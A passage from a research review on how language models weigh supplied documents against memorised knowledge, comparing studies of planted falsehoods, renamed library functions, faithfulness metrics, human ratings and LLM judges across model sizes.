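Some of the bias may also be ordinary distraction. Beyoncé is a performer at the same show, so a model that misreads the passage could pick her name regardless of what it remembered. When the experimenters blanked out the start of the wrong answer in the document, the models kept that answer slightly less often but mostly did not become more accurate. Kortukov and colleagues suspect that limited reading ability is part of the cause. A better control would add an equally plausible wrong answer that the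 model had not given. If the model chose that name just as often, memory would explain little of the bias.

Whatever its cause, the problem is likely to be more common with outdated facts than in these collections. A web page about a public office, for example, usually names previous holders as well as the current one. Kortukov and colleagues asked models questions whose answers change over time, then checked whether the models' answers appeared on web pages containing the current answers. The Llama models' answers appeared on about a third of the pages, and roughly 60 per cent of those answers were wrong. So for about one question in five, the page contained both the correct answer and the model's wrong one. The model may have memorised the wrong answer firmly, since it was once true. Tests with planted falsehoods seem most likely to be informative about real documents of this kind.

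### Swapped names and fluent passages

The way experimenters plant a falsehood also affects whether a model accepts it. Longpre and colleagues replaced a name and left the rest of the passage unchanged. One of their altered passages puts Mary Quant, a British fashion designer, at the gates of heaven as keeper of the "keys to the kingdom", but the surrounding words still point to Saint Peter. A model that gives his name may be relying on memory or on the evidence that remains in the passage. A larger model should be better at using that evidence, so name swaps can make good reading look like reliance on memory.

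Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, avoided this by having a language model write a whole passage supporting the false answer. One passage describes Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of France and mentions a government website, a royal palace and the seat of government. Nothing else in the passage contradicts the false claim. Models followed such passages about 96 per cent of the time, according to Jeripity Venkata. But when Xie and colleagues supplied evidence for both answers, the models often followed the evidence that agreed with their memory.

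Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, also swapped names but changed the number of passages. Their main system, built on the 770-million-parameter T5 model, could draw on up to 100 passages from a search engine. They replaced the correct answer in every passage, again using only questions the system had already answered correctly.

| Passages per question in training | Passages per question in the test | Memorisation ratio, Natural Questions | Memorisation ratio, TriviaQA |
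|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 14.1% | 34.8% |
| 5 | 5 | 4.8% | 16.9% |
| 20 | 20 | 2.0% | 14.5% |
| 100 | 100 | 3.6% | 8.5% |
| 100 | 1 | 1.5% | 13.3% |

The last row separates the effect of training from that of testing. A system trained with 100 passages per question almost never answered Natural Questions from memory, even when the test supplied only one passage, so training evidently mattered more than the amount of evidence in the test. The 100 passages contained the correct answer for 89 per cent of training questions, against 49 per cent for a single passage, so the system had much less reason to learn to answer without reading. This agrees with what Longpre and colleagues found when they varied the quality of the search results. On TriviaQA, more passages in the test also helped.

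A system can have a low memorisation ratio and still read inaccurately. In the test with 100 passages on Natural Questions, the system gave the planted answer 64.5 per cent of the time and the memorised one 2.4 per cent, so about a third of its answers were neither. When only some of the passages contained the planted answer, it tended to favour those that matched its memory. Search results often disagree in this way because some pages are older than others. Chen and colleagues tested only one size of T5, so their results don't show whether a larger reader would be more likely to favour passages that match its memory.

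In *FaithEval*, Ming and colleagues (2025) tested models on evidence that conflicts with common sense and found that larger models were not reliably more faithful. Results on such obvious falsehoods are probably a poor guide to how models treat plausible ones. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models items from *FaithEval* and two other sets. The models usually kept their own answers on the *FaithEval* items but usually adopted the document's answer on the others.

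Luo and colleagues built one of those other sets from advanced exam questions in psychology, economics and health. They kept questions that every model answered correctly at least 80 per cent of the time, picked the most tempting wrong option for each, and had a language model write a document arguing for it. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 relied on their own knowledge over the document most often. Google's Gemini behaved more like the two open-weight models in the test than like the other two commercial ones, so being a leading commercial model did not by itself predict resistance to false documents.

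Only about a third of the responses pointed out that the document conflicted with what the model knew. Models that did so were much more likely to keep the correct answer. Gemini and the open-weight models noted the conflict more often in their reasoning than in the answer the user would see.

Luo and colleagues also embedded the false documents in realistic requests, such as drafting an official leaflet. GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the false claim, while Claude Sonnet 5 more often refused tasks where an error could do serious harm. The memorisation ratio does not record either response well. A leaflet that corrects its source is strictly unfaithful, though many users would want the correction, and a refusal gives neither the memorised answer nor the document's.

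### After the model has committed to an answer

Jeripity Venkata (May 2026) shows how much the course of a conversation can change the result. The test used 450 questions, mostly about books and films, split into three equal groups by how many people read the subject's Wikipedia page. In one condition, a single false sentence came before the question. In another, the model first answered without the false sentence, and the next message said a new source disagreed and gave that sentence. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer. The last column comes from a smaller test of 100 questions in which the prompt told the model to rely on its own knowledge.

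| Model | Sentence alone | After its own answer | After its own answer, best-known subjects | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

Four of the five models accepted a lone sentence almost every time, whereas base models had often rejected such sentences in the capitals experiments. A very short source therefore doesn't always lead a model to answer from memory. Most of the models resisted more once they had stated an answer, especially on well-known subjects. But that answer was then part of the text they were given, so some of this resistance may reflect consistency with the conversation rather than memory.

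The instruction had the largest effect. All five models followed the false sentence almost every time when instructed to use only the document. Gemini almost always followed it in the conversation too, but usually ignored it when instructed to use its own knowledge. This means Gemini followed the sentence by default, not because it couldn't recall the facts.

These results probably overstate how readily the models abandon what they know. Without the false sentence, GPT-5.5 answered only 62 per cent of the questions correctly, and Claude only 52 per cent. On the rest, the false sentence contradicted a wrong answer or filled a gap in the model's knowledge. The effect of size is also unclear from these results, because three of the models have undisclosed sizes and the other two come from different developers. Some of the falsehoods given to Llama 4 Maverick were absurd, including the claim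 that a director who died in 1954 made *Breaking Bad*. This may explain part of its resistance to lone sentences.

Most systems that answer questions from documents show the model the document before it answers, so the first column matches them most closely. The second column is closer to a long chat in which a user asks a question, doubts the reply and then pastes in a source.

### Claims from users and documents

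Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, compared three influences on a model's answer: what it would say unaided, what a user asserts and what a document asserts. They tested 27 models on multiple-choice questions about common sense and arithmetic, and estimated how much each influence multiplied the odds of a correct answer. A model's self-reliance is its own multiplier as a share of all three. For GPT-4o on the common-sense questions, the multipliers were 69.95 for its own knowledge, 7.88 for the user and 10.53 for the document, so

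self-reliance = 69.95 / (69.95 + 7.88 + 10.53) ≈ 79%

| Smaller and larger model | Common sense, smaller | Common sense, larger | Arithmetic, smaller | Arithmetic, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o | 53% | 79% | 51% | 75% |
| Llama 3 8B and 70B, base | 52% | 38% | 7% | 11% |
| Llama 3 8B and 70B, instruction-tuned | 39% | 54% | 21% | 47% |

Self-reliance was higher in the larger model in five of the six comparisons. In base Llama 3, it was 14 points lower in the larger model, which shows that training can reverse the direction of the difference within one family.

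However, self-reliance doesn't directly measure what happens when a document is wrong, because the multipliers for users and documents come from cases where those sources asserted the correct answer. In instruction-tuned Llama 3 on arithmetic, the multiplier for the model's own knowledge hardly changed with size (8.2 against 8.9), while the document's fell from 18.5 to 6.0. The larger model gained less from a correct document. This raises the self-reliance score, but so does holding more firmly to a memory, so the score alone doesn't distinguish the two.

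Li, Chu and colleagues also looked at wrong assertions. A typical model kept its correct answer only about 31 per cent of the time when the document was wrong, and adopted the document's correct answer about 90 per cent of the time when its own was wrong. The models accepted corrections more readily than errors, but they accepted most errors too. The "documents" were short templated assertions, and sums are not memorised facts, so the results apply only loosely to long factual documents.

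### Tasks where memory should win

Some tasks call for a model to ignore a document, whereas the work described so far treats agreement with the source as the goal. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) gave models the same conflicts under different instructions. For example, they asked about the most common occupation in Kodimunai, a village in India. One passage says fishing, and another lists fields such as medicine and engineering. Both passages come from an existing collection of real contradictions, so neither is a crude planted falsehood. The researchers first established which answer matched each model's memorised knowledge.

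The table shows the share of correct answers when the passage agreed with the model's belief and when the passage plausibly contradicted that belief. The correct answer is the one given in the passage for the first task, and the model's own answer for the second task.

| Model | Use only the passage: agrees | Use only the passage: contradicts | Use only own knowledge: agrees | Use only own knowledge: contradicts |
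|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.8% | 47.2% | 82.8% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 87.4% | 70.2% | 76.7% | 25.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 56.8% | 48.9% | 55.7% | 11.9% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 25.9% | 16.0% | 57.5% | 31.6% |

The larger Qwen2.5 model relied more on the passage than the smaller one did, which helped in the first task and hurt in the second. In OLMo 2, the larger model did the opposite. A test that used only the first task would suggest that increasing model size improves faithfulness in Qwen2.5 and reduces it in OLMo 2, but would not show that the larger Qwen2.5 model was also worse at setting a passage aside.

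The OLMo comparison is weak because the larger model got only a quarter of the answers right even when the passage agreed with its memorised knowledge, so conflict between the two can't explain those errors. Each model also had its own set of questions, from 177 for the smaller OLMo model to 6,217 for the smaller Qwen model, so the differences between models may partly reflect the questions.

A plausible passage can greatly affect a strong model's answers. When GPT-5.2 was told to use its own knowledge, it scored 89.2 per cent if the passage agreed with that knowledge, 71.8 per cent if the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7 per cent if the contradiction was plausible. Under a similar instruction from Jeripity Venkata, GPT-5.5 adopted a single false sentence only 6.1 per cent of the time. The models are different, and that instruction warned that the document might contain errors.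 But a single sentence is probably easier to dismiss than a passage from a real article, and a model's beliefs about contested questions may be weaker than its memory of who directed a film.

Planted falsehoods can also distort the scoring. In one case from *Task Matters*, the passage recommends motor oil for toothache, the question is whether a person can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer is "Yes". A model that repeated the passage's advice matched the reference answer, but the judge, GPT-4o, marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. GPT-4o had been told to compare the response with the reference answer, but it also used its own knowledge. This risk is much smaller when the source is true, because a faithful answer then doesn't conflict with the judge's knowledge.

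### A changed programming library

Software provides a more practical test, because a model that relies on outdated memory writes code that fails. *Quantification du conflit entre mémoire paramétrique et mémoire contextuelle* (De Bosschere, Lyonnais and colleagues) tested Qwen3.5 models with documentation for an invented new version of NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. This version renamed every function, either by adding "_v2" (mean became mean_v2) or by capitalising the first letter (Mean). Some of the documentation explained the renaming rule, and some only listed the new names.

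The models had up to ten attempts at each of as many as 159 programming problems. The researchers ran the code twice, once on a version of the library that rejected the old names and once on ordinary NumPy with the renaming undone. Comparing the two runs separates code that is wrong from code whose only fault is using the old names. The table gives the share of its normal success that each model lost with the new documentation.

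| Qwen3.5 | Normal success rate | Lost, rule explained | Lost, names only listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 15% | 89.8% | 100.0% |
| 2B | 42% | 48.3% | 66.1% |
| 4B | 67% | 39.4% | 42.6% |
| 9B | 72% | 27.4% | 76.6% |
| 27B | 80% | 7.0% | 52.3% |
| 35B | 81% | 8.5% | 55.4% |

When the documentation explained the rule, larger models adapted far better. The old names must have appeared very often in these models' training data, so this result counts against the argument that firmer memories make larger models less faithful. The slight reversal among the largest models may be due to a difference in architecture, because the 35-billion-parameter model uses only part of its network for each token and the others use all of it.

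When the documentation only listed the names, the results show no steady trend, but the last column is misleading. It shows a much larger loss for the 9-billion-parameter model than for the 4-billion one, even though the larger model did better on both kinds of renaming (14 against 6 per cent with capitals, and 46 against 36 per cent with "_v2"). The overall figures must combine the two renamings in different proportions for different models.

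The results for capitals alone are clearer. Dividing the number of solutions that were right except for the old names by the number that were right under either set of names gives a memorisation ratio for code:

| Qwen3.5, capitals, names only listed | 2B | 4B | 9B | 35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with the new names | 2 | 9 | 21 | 32 |
| Right except for the old names | 19 | 38 | 32 | 21 |
| Memorisation ratio | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

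The ratio falls steadily as model size increases, the reverse of the trend in ConFiQA. The largest model still used the old names in two fifths of its otherwise correct solutions, although the prompt warned that code that ignored the new documentation would not run. When the documentation explained the capitals rule, none of its solutions failed solely because they used the old names. Much of the model's apparent reliance on memory was therefore a failure to notice or apply the pattern in a long list.

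De Bosschere and colleagues acknowledge that their documentation is artificial, and suggest that its implausibility made the models more likely to rely on memory. The models did better with the "_v2" suffix, which looks more like a real update than a stray capital letter does. A real release would be harder in another way, because it changes some functions and leaves the rest alone. A model then can't apply one rule throughout and must check the documentation for each function it uses.

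## Do the measures of faithfulness agree with each other?

Researchers can determine whether a model used the new function names by running the program. They have no such test for prose, so they rely on automatic metrics, human raters or other language models to judge whether an output is faithful. Their choice of measure can reverse a conclusion about how model size affects faithfulness.

The clearest disagreement is between two 2024 studies by Mahapatra and Garain. In July, they concluded that larger models write less faithful descriptions of tables and similar records, and cope worse with source-reference divergence. In November, in *An Extensive Evaluation of Factual Consistency in Large Language Models*, they concluded that larger models are more faithful and cope better with divergence. For both studies, they fine-tuned the same twelve models on the same five datasets: E2E (restaurants),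 ViGGo (video games), WikiTableText (Wikipedia tables), and DART and WebNLG (facts from knowledge graphs).

### The same models, opposite conclusions

The July study measured faithfulness with BARTScore. A BART model reads the source and gives each token of the output a probability in turn, and the score is the geometric mean of these probabilities:

BARTScore = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

A high score means, roughly, that BART assigns the output a high probability given the source. The score is not the percentage of outputs that are faithful. Differences between models were small. On WebNLG, for example, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored 0.106 and the 13-billion-parameter one scored 0.105.

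The November study replaced BARTScore with four other metrics, each of which checks an output against another text:

- SummaC-Conv splits both texts into sentences, uses a model to estimate whether each sentence of one implies each sentence of the other, and combines the results.
- AlignScore uses a model trained on several related tasks, such as fact-checking and recognising paraphrases, to score how well the output's information matches the other text.
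- QAFactEval picks out noun phrases in the output, writes a question that each one answers, answers the questions from the other text and compares the two sets of answers.
- NEOverlap compares the names of people, places and organisations.

The table shows how often the largest model in each family scored higher than the smallest, over five datasets in July and over five datasets and four metrics in November.

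| Family | July | November |
|---|---|---|
| BART | 2 of 5 | 20 of 20 |
| T5 | 3 of 5 | 20 of 20 |
| OPT | 0 of 5 | 16 of 20 |
| BLOOM | 0 of 5 | 20 of 20 |
| Llama 2 | 1 of 5 | 14 of 20 |
| All | 6 of 25 | 90 of 100 |

To compare families of very different sizes, the November study calculated a rate of change:

rate = ln(f₂/f₁) / ln(m₂/m₁)

Here f₁ and f₂ are the scores of the smallest and largest models, and m₁ and m₂ are their sizes. For SummaC-Conv on WebNLG, this gives

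T5: ln(0.4593/0.3687) / ln(0.75/0.22) ≈ 0.18

Llama 2: ln(0.5693/0.5739) / ln(13/6) ≈ −0.01

(The paper's table lists the smaller Llama 2 model at 6 billion parameters.) At these rates, doubling the size would raise T5's score by about 13 per cent and lower Llama 2's by less than 1 per cent. The two studies therefore agree that size made almost no difference for Llama 2 on this dataset. The November conclusion is based mostly on the smaller families.

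### Source or reference

BARTScore compared each output with the source. The November paper states that outputs are checked against the reference text, "or sometimes source data". It names the reference for NEOverlap but mentions the source when describing QAFactEval, so it isn't clear which text each metric used. If a metric used the reference, a model that had learned to add the kinds of detail that references contain but the source doesn't could score well without being faithful.

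In one example from WikiTableText, the table gives figures for the Jewish population of Malaysia in 1881, but the human-written reference dates them to 1988. A metric that checked outputs against this reference would penalise a model for giving the right year.

Mahapatra and Garain mix the two standards in their July study. One E2E source describes a restaurant as family-friendly, but the reference calls it child-friendly. Llama 2 13B wrote "family friendly", while three smaller models wrote "child friendly". Mahapatra and Garain present this as a case where the larger model overlooked a divergence, although its wording was closest to the source.

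The July study also scored its outputs with metrics meant to measure readability and content, which can show whether the choice of standard matters. BLEU, also used in the compression experiments, compares wording. BERTScore compares meaning, and PARENT gives credit for words found in either the reference or the source. The table again compares the smallest and largest model in each family on each dataset.

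| Metric | Compares output with | Larger model higher | Tied | Larger model lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Reference | 20 | 0 | 5 |
| BERTScore | Reference | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| PARENT | Both | 16 | 2 | 7 |
| BARTScore | Source | 6 | 3 | 16 |

The larger models' outputs resembled the references more but fitted the source less well according to BARTScore. All four metrics scored the same outputs, so differences in training or decoding can't explain this. The pattern would arise if larger models were better at learning the reference writers' habits, including adding information that isn't in the source.

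BARTScore may also have penalised larger models for their wording. If BART gives each of an output's ten tokens a probability of 0.1, the output scores 0.1. If one token has a probability of 0.001, the score falls to 0.063, whether that token is a false price or an accurate word that BART didn't expect. If one output in five contained such a word, the average would fall by about 0.007, which is as large as any gap the July study found between models of one family. A fluent model that rephrases a table more freely could therefore look less faithful without adding any unsupported facts.

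### Changes in decoding and training

The two studies also generated text differently. In the July study, the models used beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial outputs at each step and returns the most probable complete one. In the November study, they used nucleus sampling, the method from the dialogue experiments, and drew each token from the most likely tokens that together make up 95 per cent of the probability.

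Two models can differ in accuracy under random sampling even when beam search gives the same output for both. Suppose a large model gives the correct value from a table a probability of 0.9, a small model gives it 0.7, and each wrong value has a probability of 0.05. Beam search would normally choose the correct value for both. Nucleus sampling draws from only the most likely values, here those with a total probability of 0.95. That includes one wrong value for the large model and five for the small one, so their error rates are 0.05/0.95 ≈ 5 per cent and 0.25/0.95 ≈ 26 per cent. If larger models are generally more certain of the right value, the change of method alone would have helped them in November.

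The November study also changed the fine-tuning method, training only a small added set of parameters in every model, including BART and T5. This makes its comparisons between families fairer than those in the July study. The change matters less for comparisons within a family, because both studies fine-tuned all sizes the same way.

### Two formulas for divergence

The studies also measured source-reference divergence differently. The July formula uses the distinct words of the two texts:

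divergence = 1 − (words in both texts) / (words in either text)

The November formula takes word order into account:

divergence = 1 − L / (number of words in the longer text)

L is the length of the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. The table applies both formulas to three invented references for the source "name The Vaults food French area city centre", ignoring capitalisation.

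| Reference | July formula | November formula |
|---|---|---|
| The Vaults serves French food in the city centre | 1 − 6/10 = 0.40 | 1 − 5/9 = 0.44 |
| The Vaults serves cheap French food in the city centre | 1 − 6/11 = 0.45 | 1 − 5/10 = 0.50 |
| Diners in the middle of town can eat French dishes at The Vaults | 1 − 3/17 = 0.82 | 1 − 2/13 = 0.85 |

The word "cheap" is the only unsupported addition in the three sentences, and it raises the divergence by about 0.05. The third reference has by far the highest divergence, though the source supports everything in it. Both formulas therefore sort test items largely by how freely the reference is worded.

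The choice of models probably did more than the formula to reverse the conclusion about divergence. In July, Mahapatra and Garain compared T5-base, with 0.2 billion parameters, with BLOOM 7B and the two Llama 2 models. The larger models mostly did better when divergence was low, but T5-base often caught up with or overtook them when it was high. In November, they compared models within the T5, OPT and Llama 2 families, and the larger models stayed ahead at every level of divergence.

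Both results can be true, because T5-base could match Llama 2 13B on high-divergence items while T5-large beats T5-base and Llama 2 13B beats Llama 2 7B. The November comparison is better evidence about size because it stays within model families. In both studies, though, some of the fall in scores at high divergence may be an artefact, since even a perfectly faithful output will score lower against a reference that differs from the source.

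### Human ratings

Only the November study used human raters. Three graduate students checked outputs against the source and marked any that contained incorrect or irrelevant facts. The table gives the share of outputs they marked, for the smaller and then the larger model.

| Family | E2E | DART | WikiTableText |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 23%, 15% | 32%, 22% | 37%, 32% |
| OPT | 19%, 16% | 25%, 22% | 18%, 14% |
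| Llama 2 | 12%, 12% | 15%, 17% | 21%, 17% |

The larger model did better in seven of the nine comparisons. The raters worked from the source, so a resemblance to noisy references can't explain this result. That makes it the strongest support for the November conclusion.

However, the figures are hard to reconcile with the method described. Mahapatra and Garain state that the raters judged 20 texts for each model and dataset, and that the majority decided each case. Every figure should then be a multiple of 5 per cent, but only three of the 18 are. Sixty judgements could produce 14 of the figures, so the percentages may count the three raters' judgements separately. The other four figures are not possible with either 20 or 60 judgements.

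Even with 60 independent texts, rates of 23 and 15 per cent would mean 14 unfaithful texts against 9, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Three people's judgements of the same 20 texts would be even weaker evidence.

### Where the added facts came from

Neither study tested whether the added facts came from memory. One unsupported addition in the November paper describes a restaurant as "in the moderate price range". A model could easily have picked up this phrase from other restaurant descriptions in the fine-tuning data without memorising anything about the restaurant. The studies also didn't vary the noise in the training data, so they can't show whether noisy targets reduce faithfulness more in large models than in small ones.

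*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) tests the role of memory in data-to-text generation more directly, by giving models true data, data about fictional subjects, and data altered to contradict the facts. Small and medium-sized models added about twice as many unsupported statements with fictional or altered data as with true data. The large models' rate was generally stable across all three kinds of data.

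The models made the most unsupported statements about the fictional data, although no memorised fact could conflict with it. This suggests that the smaller models needed familiar material to describe a source accurately, which fits the view that larger models read better. Memory still overrode the data in some cases. Although Llama 4 Scout was told to preserve every value, it gave the true year of the Battle of White Mountain, 1620, instead of the 2013 in the data.

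### True statements that the source lacks

Human raters can also reach different results if they follow different rules for true additions. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) examined 800 of BART's summaries of BBC articles from the XSum dataset. One article mentions only "Mr Juncker", but the summary calls him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". His title and first name are correct but do not appear in the article.

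The summaries contained 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items. Annotators checked each one against the article and, if the article didn't support it, searched for it online.

| Item in the summary | Share |
|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 67.7% |
| Not in the article, but true | 15.5% |
| Not in the article, and false or impossible to confirm | 14.8% |
| In the article, but misused | 1.9% |

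BART's error rate is 32.3 per cent if every unsupported item counts as an error, and 16.8 per cent if true additions are acceptable.

Cao and colleagues also looked at where the true additions came from. They trained one model on XSum and another on a different set of news summaries, then compared the probabilities the two models gave to the added items. Many items were probable only under the model trained on XSum. Items with a large difference in probability appeared on average 2.19 times in the ten most similar XSum training examples, but only 0.77 times in the ten most similar examples from the other set. BART had therefore probably learned many of these facts during fine-tuning, so a true addition isn't necessarily a sign of knowledge from pretraining, which is what the argument about model size concerns.

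Two measures can rank a large and a small model in opposite orders if they treat true additions to the source differently. In this invented example, the large model adds more than the small one, but more of its additions are true because it has memorised more facts.

| Per 100 items | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| True additions | 8 | 24 |
| False additions | 17 | 6 |
| **Errors if all additions count** | **25** | **30** |
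| **Errors if only false additions count** | **17** | **6** |

More generally, let a be the rate of additions and t the share of them that are true. If all additions count as errors, the error rate is a. If only false ones count, it is a(1 − t). The larger model does worse under the first rule and better under the second whenever

1 < a_large / a_small < (1 − t_small) / (1 − t_large)

In the example, the middle term is 1.2 and the upper limit is 3.4, so the large model could add more than three times as much as the small one and still make fewer false statements. Tao and colleagues found that larger models' additions were more often true, which makes this kind of reversal plausible.

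Counting all additions as errors makes sense when the reader will treat the output as a record of the source. A doctor reading a summary of a patient's notes needs every symptom in it to come from the notes, even if the symptom is typical of the disease. The strict rule is also easier to apply, because a checker needs only the source.

The more lenient rule suits a news summary for readers who may not know who Juncker is. Maynez and colleagues argue that a good summary for a particular audience draws on an understanding of the subject and the readers. But someone then has to check each addition, and a title that was correct when the model's training text was written may now belong to someone else.

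### What judge models count as faithful

Many recent tests use a language model to judge faithfulness, and the published prompts for these judges set different rules. A judge prompt in *Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression* (2026) forbids any new fact from the model's own knowledge. *HalluScan* (2026) has its judge assess each claim against both the supplied text and general knowledge. The prompt in *Play Favorites* (2025) treats an answer as unfaithful if it contradicts the source, or if it goes beyond the source when the task implies that the answer must be based on the source.

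Juncker's title would fail under the first prompt and probably pass under the second. Under the third, it would fail in a summary but could pass in a reply to an open-ended question. All three studies call the result faithfulness. The first prompt also counts broken or repetitive text as a hallucination, which could lower the scores of weak small models for reasons unrelated to the source.

### Judges with memories of their own

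A judge model, like the models it judges, can also ignore the text it is meant to check against. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested how well 13 judges grade answers to factual questions. They replaced the correct reference answer with a wrong one and told the judge to grade by the reference. Half the candidate answers matched the reference and half did not, so a judge that always gave the same verdict would score 50 per cent. The table shows how accurately seven of the judges graded with the original reference and with a random replacement, such as a different person's name.

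| Judge | Science questions (SciQ) | Mostly "who" questions (PopQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0%, then 36.2% | 99.2%, then 85.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 95.0%, then 45.7% | 98.6%, then 87.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 92.7%, then 35.1% | 97.3%, then 90.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6%, then 49.3% | 99.5%, then 86.5% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning | 99.0%, then 85.2% | 99.7%, then 97.8% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5%, then 49.8% | 98.0%, then 70.9% |
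| GPT-5 | 97.6%, then 95.3% | 99.7%, then 99.3% |

The judges' most common error was rejecting an answer that matched the altered reference. The drop in grading performance almost disappeared when the altered reference agreed with the judge's memorised knowledge, so the judges could follow the grading instructions but often didn't when these conflicted with that knowledge. The drop was also smaller when the altered reference sounded plausible.

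Larger judges were not consistently better. On one set of questions, Qwen2.5 32B and Qwen3 30B were more affected than the 7B and 4B models from the same families. Reasoning made much more difference than size, at least in Qwen3 30B. But asking GPT-4o to reason step by step increased its drop on the science questions from 48.7 to 66.2 points, so the benefit of reasoning in Qwen3 presumably comes from its training.

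GPT-5's results suggest that newer judges may have largely overcome the problem, but Sun and colleagues warn that the bias may be worse in stronger models. In 50 examples that two people and GPT-4o graded, agreement was 0.90 between the people and 0.79 between GPT-4o and a person, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Their warning rests partly on GPT-5.2 doing badly when told to ignore a plausible passage and use its own knowledge. That result suggests the opposite, because the model gave the passage too much weight. Their better evidence is that GPT-5.2 lost about 31 points when told to use only the passage and the passage was implausible, though they did not test it as a judge.

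Both experiments concern the grading of answers. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) tested GPT-4o mini as a grader of summaries, using articles altered to support false claims. It scored a true but unsupported summary above a false but supported one in about 3 per cent of cases. With unaltered articles, it scored the unsupported summary higher in only 0.2 per cent. The effect is real but far smaller than in the grading of swapped answers.

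Older metrics have worse problems. When Ramprasad and Wallace added empty phrases such as "the document discusses" to summaries, the scores of several metrics, including SummaC-Conv and AlignScore, rose by 0.1 to 0.15. This was often more than the difference between summaries by large and small models. It is also more than the 0.09 by which the larger T5 model outscored the smaller one on SummaC-Conv in the November study's WebNLG results. Fine-tuning did not encourage the T5 models to write such phrases, but a metric this sensitive to empty wording could also respond to differences in style that come with size.

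A judge may also favour the output of a system built on the same model. In *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 accepted 33.7 per cent of the facts that a system built on DeepSeek-V3 had added to a database, while Qwen2.5 7B accepted 14.1 per cent. Qwen was more lenient than DeepSeek towards additions by a system built on Qwen, but not towards those by a different system, so the gap may not be due only to the smaller judge being stricter.

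Tamber and colleagues found little sign that judges favour their own outputs when they compared judges. Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked itself second, behind OpenAI's o3-mini, while o3-mini and Llama 4 Maverick both ranked Gemini first. A majority vote of three judges was often more accurate than a single judge.

In comparisons of model size, the most worrying error would be for a judge to accept true additions because they match its own memorised knowledge. Suppose a judge is told to count every addition as an error but misses half of the true ones in the invented example. It would count 21 errors for the small model (4 true additions and 17 false) and 18 for the large model (12 true and 6 false). The correct counts are 25 and 30, so the large model would wrongly appear more faithful. None of these studies measured how often judges miss true additions to an unaltered source, so the size of this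 error in published comparisons is unknown.

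## Can prompting, decoding or training restore reliance on the source?

Researchers have tried to make models more faithful to the source by changing the prompt, the decoding method or the training. The results also offer evidence about why models depart from the source. If a short round of training makes a large model as faithful as a small one, the number of parameters doesn't determine how faithful a model is. If the remedy helps both models equally, the effect of size remains. Distinguishing these cases requires results for both sizes before and after the remedy, which few studies report.

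### Asking for the narrator's opinion

The easiest remedy is to reword the question. In 2023 Zhou and colleagues tried several wordings on passages with planted falsehoods. One adds "based on the given text" to the question. Another presents the passage as a statement by a man called Bob and asks for the answer "in Bob's opinion". No model has memorised Bob's opinions, so the answer can only come from the passage. They also tried adding a short instruction to read the passage, and up to 16 worked examples, to the prompt. The table gives the memorisation ratio.

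| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 35.2% | 44.6% |
| "Based on the given text" | 16.6% | 26.4% |
| Bob's opinion | 11.0% | 16.4% |
| Bob's opinion, with an instruction | 9.1% | 15.1% |
| The same, with examples that use altered passages | 3.0% | 5.2% |

GPT-3.5 also gave the planted answer more often, in 79.1 per cent of cases with Bob's opinion and an instruction, against 59.0 per cent with the plain question, so the improvement is not an artefact of how the ratio is calculated. When the passages were true, the new wording lowered the score by less than two points.

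It is unclear whether the answer to a plain question about who runs Twitter should describe the passage or the world. Models that answer from memory in these tests may therefore often be interpreting an ambiguous request reasonably. Worked examples also affect how a model interprets the request. Examples with true passages raised GPT-3.5's ratio on the plain question from 35.2 to 53.3 per cent, presumably because the model could have answered those examples without reading the passages. Goyal and colleagues found the same effect in fine-tuning.

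Zhou and colleagues also compared four OpenAI models, whose sizes they gave as 0.3 to 175 billion parameters. The prompt that combined Bob's opinion with an instruction worked best at every size. With or without this prompt, the ratio generally fell with size on facts that each model knew, but rose with size on the full set of questions. The smallest model knew only 121 of the answers and the largest knew 2,773, so the larger models had far more memorised answers they could give instead of following the text.

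The technique is less reliable on some later models. When Bi and colleagues tested it on ConFiQA's single-fact questions, Llama 3 8B gave the planted answer slightly less often with it (32.7 per cent) than without it (35.8 per cent).

### A strict instruction at many sizes

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, gave 39 models of 0.6 to 70 billion parameters the same strict instruction to answer only from the passage and say "I don't know" if it lacks the answer. They paired each passage with a copy that had the key information removed. Some passages came from ConFiQA, in both true and altered versions. The table covers two model families, with Qwen3's reasoning mode switched off. The last column averages four sets of questions.

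| Model | Correct, true passage | Planted answer, altered passage | Answered although the passage lacked the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 80% | 44% | 48% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 77% | 40% | 48% |
| Qwen3 4B | 86% | 37% | 27% |
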